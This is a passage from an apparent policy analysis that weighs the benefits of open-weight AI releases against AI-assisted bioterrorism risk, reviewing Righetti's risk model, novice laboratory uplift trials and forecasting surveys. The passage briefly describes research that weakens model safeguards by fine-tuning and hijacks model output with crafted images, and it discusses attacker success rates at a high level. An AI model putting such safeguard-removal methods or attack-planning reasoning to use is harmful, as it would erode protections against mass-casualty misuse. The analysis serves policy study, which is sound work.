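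Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted have been open. Scientists customised the model in 40% of open-model adoptions and 18% of closed-model adoptions. But nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than one billion parameters, and in every field the typical model was at least three years old when the paper using it came out. Most were vision models, which scientists use to analyse images. By 2024, scientists across all fields had adopted models with at least 100 billion parameters fewer than 10,000 times, and that count includes closed models such as GPT-4.

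A rule that restricted only the most capable new models would therefore have left nearly all of this research unaffected. It might still have had a downside, since papers that used larger models tended to appear in more prominent journals, and a tenfold increase in model size was associated with 1.2 times as many citations. This is a correlation, and it may arise because well-funded groups can afford larger models and also attract more citations. From 2020 to 2023, scientists' use of closed models grew by 423% a year, from a small base, while their use of open models grew by 24% a year.

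Counts like these don't show what scientists would have done without open-weight models. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) addresses that question more directly by studying a single release, that of Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Habibi tracked activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models and a comparison group of about 4,800 who had worked on popular projects unrelated to AI. Subtracting the change in the comparison group from the change among the researchers, a method called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all programmers alike. On this measure, the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% after the release, depending on the period and the statistical method.

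The method cannot separate LLaMA's effect from that of other events that affected only language-model researchers, such as the release of ChatGPT three months earlier. These researchers' activity was already rising faster than the comparison group's before LLaMA came out. Habibi adjusted for this earlier trend and, in one version, used only data from before GPT-4's release in mid-March. The effect was smaller but still clear. Habibi nevertheless warns against strong causal claims, partly because there was no record of which researchers had used LLaMA.

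GitHub activity also measures effort, which does not necessarily lead to more discoveries. LLaMA was not a typical open release either. Meta first offered it to researchers under a non-commercial licence, and the weights leaked publicly about a week later. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the restricted access Meta gave researchers.

### Innovation figures that belong to something else

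The most prominent review of evidence on innovation is the Linux Foundation's *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI* (2025), which Meta commissioned. Nagle, the foundation's chief economist, summarised it in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025), which presents findings about open AI alongside findings about AI in general and ordinary open-source software.

| Finding | What it concerns |
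|---|---|
| About 63% of companies actively use open models | Open models |
| 89% of organisations that have adopted AI use open-source AI somewhere | Open-source AI |
| Two-thirds of organisations say open-source AI is cheaper to deploy | Open-source AI (opinion) |
| AI can cut a business unit's costs by more than 50% | AI in general |
| 95% of hiring managers surveyed planned no job cuts because of AI | AI in general |
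| Skill with AI tools may raise wages by more than 20% | AI in general |
| Countries that contribute more to open-source projects have more new startups | Open-source software |
| Companies would spend 3.5 times more on software without open source | Open-source software |

The first three rows show that open AI is popular and that its users think it saves money, but none of them measures innovation. Nagle lists the link between open AI and startups, patents and more efficient research among the questions that still need study. The review has also drawn criticism for its sponsor's influence. According to ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*, critics said the review essentially served to market Meta's Llama models. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, objected that Llama does not qualify as open source and that neither Meta nor the study acknowledged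 this.

When such figures appear side by side, readers can easily credit openness with the value of AI in general. In *The Value of Open Source AI for APEC Economies*, another Linux Foundation report, Hermansen and Sandberg (2025) cite an estimate that AI adoption could raise productivity in some Asia-Pacific economies by up to $3.8 trillion through 2038. Tech Edition's *APEC economies turn to open source AI for sustainable growth* (2025) presented that figure as what open-source AI could generate. A later Linux Foundation report on Canada (2026) also promotes open-source AI alongside estimates for AI in general, including 35,000 new jobs and an 8% gain in productivity.

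The $3.8 trillion should be corrected by subtracting what people would have gained from closed models alone. If, hypothetically, 95% of it would arrive without open weights, openness would account for $190 billion, or about $15 billion a year over 13 years. The result depends almost entirely on the real percentage, which nobody has measured.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) acknowledge that few studies address the economic impact of advanced open-weight models. They infer a possible value from two estimates of the value of open-source technology. The first, from a European Commission study, is €65 billion to €95 billion a year for the European Union. They describe that study as covering open science, but it covered open-source software and hardware. The second is that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national income worldwide in the long run.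 Both estimates are relevant only if open model weights create economic value in the same way as open-source software.

### The $8.8 trillion estimate for software

The best-known estimate of this kind, $8.8 trillion, comes from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. Whitacre (2024) explains their method in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*. They first used COCOMO II, a standard model for estimating the labour needed to write software, to estimate that writing every widely used open-source package once would cost $4.15 billion. They then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies that use it, as if each company had to rewrite the package for itself. The claim that companies would spend 3.5 times more on software without open-source software comes from comparing the resulting $8.8 trillion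 with the $3.4 trillion they spent in 2020.

Whitacre, a software developer who has tried to value open source himself, objects that companies would not all rewrite the same code, because somebody would write it once and sell it to the rest. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou consider this case in an appendix, assuming that a single firm rebuilds each package and charges for it. Whitacre reads their result as $177 million, about 50,000 times less than the headline figure. The headline figure also depends on its assumptions, and ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion according to the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*. Heise's *Harvard study* reports that a single programming language, Go, accounts for more than $5 trillion of the value to users.

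The method makes even less sense for model weights. COCOMO II estimates the work of human programmers, whereas the main cost of a large model is the computing power used to train it. Suppose a model costs $50 million to train and 10,000 companies use it. Multiplying the two gives $500 billion, about 14 times what Nagle and Yue estimated that businesses spent on access to all language models in 2025. No company would spend $50 million retraining the model when it could pay for a closed one that does the same job. The extra price of the closed model is therefore a much better measure of what a company would lose without the open one.

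The $8.8 trillion is also the one-off cost of replacing software built up over decades, while B in the release calculation is a benefit per year. A software package may stay in use for many years, but newer models often replace open ones within months.

### Scrutiny and the spread of power

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) attributes both wider research and the decentralisation of power to people's ability to use and adapt open models without central control. Elizabeth Seger, who co-wrote the paper, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. If only a few companies can run the best models, those companies decide who may use them, on what terms, and how much outsiders learn about the models' flaws. Once the weights are public, regulators, academics and rival companies can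 test the developer's claims for themselves. A country or organisation that loses access to a closed service can carry on with an open model it already holds.

There is good evidence that outsiders find flaws this way. Miller and colleagues describe a team that used access to a model's internals to design images that controlled the model's output more than 80% of the time. Another team identified the internal layers most important for refusing harmful requests and edited them to make the model harder to trick. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Some of this research addresses problems that publication itself made worse, such as the ease of removing safeguards, so it would be odd to count all of it as a benefit of publication. But findings often carry over to closed models, and some tests work on both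 kinds. For example, researchers showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the safeguards of both the open Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-model developer Z.AI, argue that open weights spread power by lowering barriers to entry, letting developing countries adapt advanced AI, and giving more people influence over how societies govern it. They do not estimate the size of any of these effects.

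The cost of hardware limits who gains this independence. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between releasing a model and making it accessible, and calculate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, and DeepSeek-V3 about $256,000, not including servers. A ministry or a large university can afford that, but most small organisations would have to rent computers or use a smaller model. The strongest open models now come mainly from Chinese companies, so a country that builds on them may also replace one set of foreign suppliers with another, since it can keep the model it has but still depends on others to publish new ones.

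These benefits are hard to price, partly because nobody buys them. Citizens gain from living in a country where power is dispersed even if they have never used an open model, so the value of that gain cannot be inferred from spending. The main benefit is also avoiding a rare event, a dangerous concentration of power. If it never happens, no one can tell whether open models prevented it. The claim that open models help prevent loss of control of AI has the same problem. People also disagree about how valuable it is to disperse power, and a government that fears its rivals may see some dispersal as a drawback.

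Even basic information about how people use open models is missing. Casper and colleagues warn that the scattered use of these models makes cost-benefit analysis difficult. When they wrote, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, but the download count doesn't measure how many people ran the model, or whether they used it to audit an AI system or to write advertisements.

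### Adding the benefits without counting them twice

Several of these benefits overlap with each other or with customers' savings. Tse and colleagues list competition under the spread of power, but an estimate of savings already includes any price cuts that competition causes. Research on compression makes models cheaper to run, so some of its value also reaches customers as savings. Suppose an open model saves a firm $100,000 and the firm spends that money on a new product that earns $120,000. The firm is $120,000 better off than if it had paid its old supplier, but an analyst who counted both figures would record $220,000.

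Safety work can also be double counted across the two sides of the calculation. If outside testers find a weakness and developers fix it, the chance of an attack falls. That reduction belongs in Δp, the added annual probability of catastrophe, and an analyst who also included the value of the same work in B would count it twice.

Analysts who fear exaggerating a benefit may leave it out when they have no reliable number for it, which in effect values it at zero. For research, at least, zero is certainly wrong. Giving a range avoids this mistake. The lower end should use only assumptions that a sceptic would accept, and the upper end should use the most favourable assumptions that are still reasonable.

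For research, this example starts with estimates by Trišović and colleagues that in 2023 about 60,500 papers used a foundation model unchanged and 20,700 customised one. If 78% of the models were open, about 63,000 papers relied on open models. Customisation was more common with open models, so roughly 18,000 of the 20,700 papers probably customised an open one. The other numbers in this example are invented.

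| | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 18,000 | 63,000 |
| Value of each paper to society | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Share of that value lost without open weights | 10% | 100% |
| Value of open weights to research per year | $180 million | $31.5 billion |

The lower end counts only papers whose authors customised a model, and assumes that most of them would have found another project nearly as good. The upper end assumes that every paper using an open model would have disappeared. The upper end is 175 times the lower, mostly because of that last assumption. A study of what researchers do when they lose access to a model would therefore narrow the range more than a better count of papers.

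Both ends of the range cover every open model ever released. If 1,000 papers a year depended on one new frontier model, its release would be worth $10 million to $500 million under the same assumptions. A ban on that model alone would risk only this smaller amount, since researchers would keep the older models.

The cost of a substitute can lower the upper estimate of what research would lose without open weights. If a government could give vetted researchers access to the weights in secure facilities for $2 billion a year, the annual loss could not exceed $2 billion plus the value of whatever the facilities could not reproduce, including the work of people they excluded. Rebuilding costs are a legitimate guide to value when the analyst uses the cheapest adequate way of rebuilding. The $8.8 trillion estimate is instead based on every user rebuilding separately.

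Counting papers does not measure the benefit of spreading power, but an analyst could treat that benefit as a small reduction in the chance of a very large loss. If open models cut the annual chance of a lasting concentration of power by 1 in 10,000, and avoiding it were worth $10 trillion, the benefit would be $1 billion a year. If they cut it by 1 in 100,000, the benefit would be $100 million a year. These probabilities are guesses, but an analyst who accepts rough probabilities for a deliberate epidemic cannot reject them here just because they are rough. Analysts can fairly ask for evidence of the same quality on both sides, and advocates of open models have so far produced much less of it.

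A more modest approach is to weigh the other benefits and harms first, then ask how much the spread of power would have to be worth to change the decision. If the other benefits of a release fell $2 billion a year short of its expected harm, the spread of power would have to be worth about $6 a year to each of roughly 340 million Americans. Voters and officials can debate whether it is worth that much without first agreeing on the probability of tyranny.

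## Estimating deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks

Calculating the harm requires Δp, the added annual chance of an attack, and D, the deaths it would cause. Terrorists have never started an epidemic, so nobody can take either number from past attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, instead breaks the problem into six smaller quantities and estimates each one. This report for the research non-profit GovAI is the fullest public model of the risk. It concludes that AI able to coach novices through the work might raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

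### The scenario

Righetti considers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. In the scenario, they make and release a known virus, causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The scenario excludes governments, larger groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person, so the results are better read as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI of this ability.

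The AI in the scenario is hypothetical and has passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who can make a known virus within three months. In the second, STEM graduates use the AI to draft attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study. The estimates assume no new safeguards, because Righetti wants decision-makers to see what safeguards would be worth.

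The formula is a single multiplication:

expected deaths per year = people × share able to succeed in the laboratory × share not stopped × share who would try that year × chance of an epidemic × deaths if one occurs

The first four quantities differ by education. Where the table shows two values, the second is the one with AI.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
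| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to succeed in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Not stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic after a release | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if an epidemic occurs | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

### The evidence for each quantity

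The number of people is the easiest to estimate, because US surveys count the degrees universities award each year. Righetti adds up the graduates of working age, discounts older biologists whose skills may be out of date, removes people who could not afford to try, and scales the US total up to the world. The results could be wrong by a factor of two to four, which is a small error for this subject.

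Experts disagree sharply about how likely people are to succeed in the laboratory. Some told Righetti that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others said most novices could manage with online courses. An earlier panel of 12 experts put the chance of success at 0% to 5% for novices and 55% to 75% for highly skilled people. A larger survey, with the Forecasting Research Institute, implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for PhDs. The 1% and 20% in the table are judgements that draw on both the panel and the survey.

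Righetti expects about a third of attackers who put in a month of work to last three months, and 8% to last a year. The typical survey respondent thought a STEM graduate's chance of success would rise from 0.8% after three months to 7% after twelve. Most of the predicted successes therefore come from the few who keep going for at least a year. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to help the many who give up after three to six months.

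People who could succeed in a well-equipped laboratory may still fail outside one, because they attract police attention, botch the release or cannot get supplies. Righetti compares several rough guides to the success rate. If four separate obstacles each defeated 30% of attackers, 24% would get past all of them. In a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 45% succeeded, but only 20% of the attempts involving biological agents did. Righetti assigns PhDs a higher success rate than the other groups because they can more easily explain what they are doing.

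The report's tables mislabel this row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The numbers are success rates, as the text defines them. Righetti starts with 33,000 PhDs who could succeed in the laboratory and ends with 22,000 who could also carry out an attack, which is a success rate of two-thirds. Anyone who took the label literally would conclude that the authorities stop most PhDs and few novices. The summary table also gives 33% for the two less-skilled groups where the body of the report gives 26%, but this changes the annual chance of an epidemic only from 0.16% to 0.17%.

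The share who would try has the weakest evidence and gets its own discussion below.

A released virus may also fail to spread. Righetti assumes a 40% chance that some known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that releasing it then starts an epidemic. The product is 16%, which the report rounds to 20%. Survey respondents split into two groups over whether a suitable virus is already known. The estimate relies heavily on private conversations, and Righetti withholds the details for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check it as they can the number of graduates.

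Estimates of the death toll come from the long and fairly detailed record of natural epidemics, but the average depends heavily on how an analyst treats the largest ones. Righetti uses 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

### The results

In the baseline case, 20% of 150,000 PhDs could succeed in the laboratory and 67% of those would not be stopped, which leaves about 20,000. At 0.3 attempts per million people, they contribute a 0.6% annual chance of an attack. STEM graduates add 0.16% and everyone else 0.05%, for a total of 0.81%. One release in five causes an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.16%. With AI, the same steps give 1.14%.

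These percentages are close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%, but the resulting death estimates are about twice the published ones. Multiplying 0.16% by 2.5 million gives about 4,000 deaths a year, compared with the published 2,000, and the AI scenario gives about 28,000 instead of 14,000.

The published figures differ because they come from a simulation. Righetti gave each quantity a range, then had a computer draw a value from every range and multiply them, 100,000 times. The headline figure is the median, with half of the results above it and half below. The range for deaths per epidemic is skewed, so a few very high values pull up the average. If it is lognormal (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the number), a range of 100,000 to 10 million has a median of 1 million and an average of about 2.7 million. The table's 2.5 million is therefore close to the average, while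 the headline deaths reflect something closer to the median.

| | Annual chance of an epidemic (90% interval) | Expected deaths per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| Righetti, with AI | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Reviewers, with AI | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

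The extra 12,000 deaths a year amount to a loss of about $100 billion at $8.75 million per death, a figure Righetti takes from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. The Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million would raise the loss to $170 billion.

Expected deaths are an average, but the headline figure is a median, and the report does not give the average of the simulated results. If the results are also roughly lognormal, the intervals imply averages of about 8,000 deaths without AI and 58,000 with it. The increase would then be about 50,000 deaths a year, valued at more than $400 billion. This reconstruction is rough, but it shows that $100 billion is not a cautious upper figure even if all the assumptions are right.

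The reviewers were six experts in biology or security and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Their median estimates imply about 6,000 extra deaths a year, half of Righetti's figure. The experts' estimates alone imply an increase of only 2,000, from 5,000 to 7,000. All 11 reviewers had read a draft that explained the author's own numbers, so their broad agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Individuals also disagreed much more than the medians suggest, and on some questions one reviewer's entire range lay above another's.

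In a more severe scenario, AI also helps attackers find new viruses. Righetti then assumes a higher chance that a release causes an epidemic (30%) and more deaths (10 million), which brings expected deaths to 52,000 a year. Most of the further increase comes from the deadlier epidemics, since the annual chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%.

### Where the increase comes from

The trial in the AI scenario would measure only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates. Raising that rate alone from 1% to 11% increases the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.47%, about a third of the full increase to 1.14%. Righetti then assumes that the same AI would double the success rate of PhDs and multiply that of people without STEM degrees by ten, which brings the chance to 0.69%. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that twice as many people without PhDs would attempt an attack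 once they knew AI had improved their odds.

Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on a guess about how would-be terrorists would respond to better technology. The guess is reasonable, because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. Righetti warns that ignoring this effect could lead analysts to underestimate the risk badly, but a laboratory trial could not confirm the effect.

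The share not stopped stays the same in the AI scenario, even though one of the two tests concerns attack plans. Righetti assumes that AI helps with planning, but that this is roughly offset because the people who need AI to succeed in the laboratory are less capable on average than those who could succeed alone.

In the scenario, AI also shifts most of the risk from PhDs to STEM graduates. On the baseline values, PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk, although STEM graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. With AI, STEM graduates account for 60%. If the AI helped novices much less than the scenario assumes, most of the risk would still come from people who already have the training.

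### How many people would try

The most uncertain quantity is the share of people who would attempt an attack. For PhDs and for STEM graduates, Righetti's 90% interval runs from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate. Expected deaths are proportional to this share. AI would add 1,200 expected deaths a year, worth about $10 billion, if the true rates for every group were a tenth of those in the table, and 120,000, worth about $1 trillion, if they were ten times those in the table.

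The evidence is mostly analogies. Righetti found about two cases in 30 years of STEM graduates who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they had been able to, which suggests a rate of 0.01 per million people per year. Another approach assumes such attempts are about as common as publicly known plots to assassinate US presidents, which gives 0.1. The 0.03 in the table lies between the two. Survey answers for STEM graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million, and Righetti suspects some respondents misunderstood the question.

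More years of history would not help much, because the rates in question are so low. Righetti estimates a 1% annual chance that someone releases such a virus, with an interval from 0.1% to 8%. The chance of going 20 years without a release is 82% at a 1% annual rate, 98% at 0.1%, and 19% at 8%. Twenty years without a release is therefore some evidence against the top of the range, but it hardly distinguishes a 1% annual chance from a 0.1% one. Looking further back adds little, since much of the relevant biology is only about 20 years old.

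Failed attempts would be more informative, but few of them become public. A rate of 0.03 per million a year across all 20 million STEM graduates means one serious attempt worldwide about every 20 months. In the baseline, 99% of those people could not succeed in the laboratory, and many might give up without anyone noticing. Police also do not publicise every plot they stop. Some experts believed that the number of Americans intending to use one particular poison each year was more than 30 times what public cases suggest.

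Motives also change. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and Righetti notes that media coverage or a single shocking event could inspire imitators. Outside researchers cannot ethically or practically run a trial to measure the intention to commit mass murder, as they can for laboratory skill, though intelligence agencies may have better data on motives.

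### The evidence on uplift in 2024

AI affects the formula most directly through laboratory skill, and in 2024 researchers had very little evidence about this effect. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) examined how language models and specialised biological tools might affect the steps from obtaining a design to releasing a virus. Righetti cites it as an example of the view that talk of AI-assisted bioterrorism was speculative.

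Experiments at the time gave sceptics good grounds for doubt. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with AI and those written with the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance. Both studies tested written work, so they did not show whether AI could help a novice in the laboratory.

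Evidence from computer-based tasks contradicts the sceptical position. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems.

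### The laboratory trials

Access to AI models that give strong written answers did not clearly help novices with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), with Righetti as a senior author, ran the largest randomised trial of the question so far from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to AI and the internet, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

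Participants worked alone for four hours each weekday for eight weeks on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters against dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

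The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was widest on one of the core tasks, which 69% completed with AI and 55% without. That difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

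Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but it could have slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests because so few people in either group finished the tasks. The researchers had expected success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the tasks proved harder than expected, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It provides better evidence about large effects. A simple 95% interval for the difference on the core tasks runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. A rise of 10 points, the size in Righetti's scenario, is hard to reconcile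 with that result.

However, it does not directly test the scenario. Participants had eight weeks instead of three months, and they worked on separate, partly simplified tasks with all the materials at hand. Having to obtain supplies and connect the steps would make an attacker's work harder, but having more time to work and practise using AI would make it easier.

Two earlier laboratory studies were too small to add much evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person study by Anthropic, which found no evidence of uplift, and a ten-person pilot, whose results leaned in favour of AI but were inconclusive.

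### Why AI helped so little in the laboratory

A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. Participants in both groups of the 2025 trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

The AI models also frequently gave participants incorrect advice, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis of their conversations by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. For one task, the models recommended the wrong items and the wrong method, while newer models from 2026 recommended the right ones. If wrong answers were a large part of the problem, repeating the trial with current models could produce quite different results.

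Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society should not count on inexperience for protection. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the novices without AI mastered a core task that the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But only about one in 15 completed all three core tasks, so someone who can sometimes do each step may still rarely complete the whole sequence.

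More accurate advice does not guarantee more success either. Before the 2025 trial, AI models already scored better than most experts on written tests, and many people expected a large effect, but the trial did not find one. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 forecasters and experts gave a median forecast of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts.

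Developers still test newer models mostly through written exercises. Before releasing its Beam model, the company Reflection had 20 people write plans with either Beam or Kimi K3, and concluded in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that neither model gives novices material help. The study was too limited to support such a firm conclusion because it had few participants, one extreme result and no laboratory work. Comparing Beam with an existing open model is a sensible way to look for marginal risk, but it does not show how much either model helps beyond what is already on the internet.

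### Expected deaths at the measured level of uplift

The trial's results can replace the hypothetical ones in Righetti's formula. The first row below multiplies the laboratory success of everyone without a biology PhD by the trial's pooled estimate, and the second multiplies it by the top of the estimate's interval. The third doubles laboratory success only for people with a biology PhD, as the AI scenario assumes. All three rows keep every other quantity at its baseline value and apply the resulting percentage increase in risk to the published figure of 2,000 deaths.

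| Change caused by AI | Added expected deaths per year | Value at $8.75 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Success of non-PhDs × 1.42 | about 200 | $2 billion |
| Success of non-PhDs × 2.62 | about 800 | $7 billion |
| Success of PhDs × 2 | about 1,500 | $13 billion |
| Righetti's full AI scenario | 12,000 | $105 billion |

The uplift measured in novices therefore accounts for only a small part of the $100 billion. Doubling trained biologists' success rate would matter more than even the highest estimate of novice uplift, but the 2025 trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A trial with experienced biologists would fill this larger gap in the evidence, although its results would be more sensitive to publish.

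Righetti's formula is roughly consistent with one set of forecasts. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25% in a repeat of the trial. The median forecast for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including laboratory accidents, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Multiplying the success rate of everyone without a PhD by five in Righetti's formula, with nothing else changed, also roughly doubles the risk.

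After seeing the results, the same forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Even the 2030 figure would be a 10-point rise only if no more than 1% of novices succeeded without AI. These forecasts may be too low, since Parry and colleagues note that AI benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models, whose results would be a better guide than the forecasts or the 2025 data.

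## How much of the risk comes from releasing the weights

Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra deaths a year is for the effect of having AI that can coach novices, compared with not having it. If the alternative to open release is a closed service, only the deaths that the closed service would have prevented count against publishing the weights. The closest published figures to an estimate of those deaths come from a 2025 survey of experts, but they combine the effect of closed weights with the effects of other measures.

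### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

The survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The institute chose the generalists for their record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

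The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The institute then described 13 abilities that AI might have by early 2026 and asked how each would change the forecast. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, the median forecast rose to 1.5% a year. Several other abilities had about the same effect, and the generalists gave similar answers.

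Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast is now 1.5% because its condition has been met, but later evidence suggests a lower figure. After o3's result, Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group, whose median forecast was still 0.3%. Most of that group lowered their forecasts slightly after seeing the laboratory trial's results. The experts in the first survey may have assumed that an AI able to pass the written test would also be good at coaching people through the work.

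Participants also estimated how much protective measures would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus in a laboratory, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The median fell to 0.4% when three measures were in force together: governments required the most capable models to be closed, developers added safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's refusal training), and major economies required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The measures also brought the risk close to the baseline in a milder scenario, where AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to make a virus.

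### Why the survey does not isolate closed weights

In the second scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk, and the measures remove 0.85 of those points. Supporters of closed models could credit this drop to keeping weights private, while supporters of open models could credit it to DNA screening. The institute makes the second reading easier because its list of key findings mentions only screening and safeguards against jailbreaks. The requirement to keep weights closed appears further down in the summary and in the institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

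Neither document gives a forecast for closed weights alone. The institute treats closed weights and jailbreak safeguards as one measure and screening as another. Pairing closed weights with safeguards makes sense, because a closed model that answers every question protects nobody, and users can strip the safeguards from an open one. But even if each measure had its own forecast, the first would show the combined value of closed weights and safeguards, which is more than the value of keeping the weights private.

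How much of the 0.85-point reduction comes from closing the models depends on how well screening works alone. If screening alone would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.5%, closing the models as well would remove only another 0.1 points, or at least 100 expected deaths a year, since every epidemic in the survey kills at least 100,000 people. If screening alone would lower the risk only to 1.1%, which also fits the published figures, closing the models would remove another 0.7 points, or at least 700 expected deaths a year.

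Screening also stops some attackers who never use AI, so the remaining AI risk is not necessarily 0.1 points, the difference between the 0.4% and the old 0.3%. If screening cut the risk without AI to 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 points. The figures are also group medians, and the difference between two medians may not match the difference any one expert had in mind.

Participants imagined a rule covering every frontier model, so even a separate figure for closed weights would be better for estimating the effect of a law than the effect of releasing one model's weights.

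### What determines the share due to openness

A simple formula can stand in for the missing forecast:

added risk from open weights = risk that AI adds when anyone can use it freely × share of its help that existing open models do not already give × share of attackers whom the closed model's safeguards would stop × share of attacks that would get past DNA screening

The table uses the survey's 0.95 points for the first term, which assumes that participants were picturing unrestricted access. The other inputs are invented.

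| Situation | Help not already available | Stopped by closed safeguards | Gets past screening | Added annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First open model of its ability | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0.86 points |
| Same, but closed safeguards are weak | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0.29 points |
| Same as the first row, with good screening | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0.26 points |
| A similar open model already exists | 10% | 90% | 100% | 0.09 points |
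| Middling values throughout | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0.17 points |

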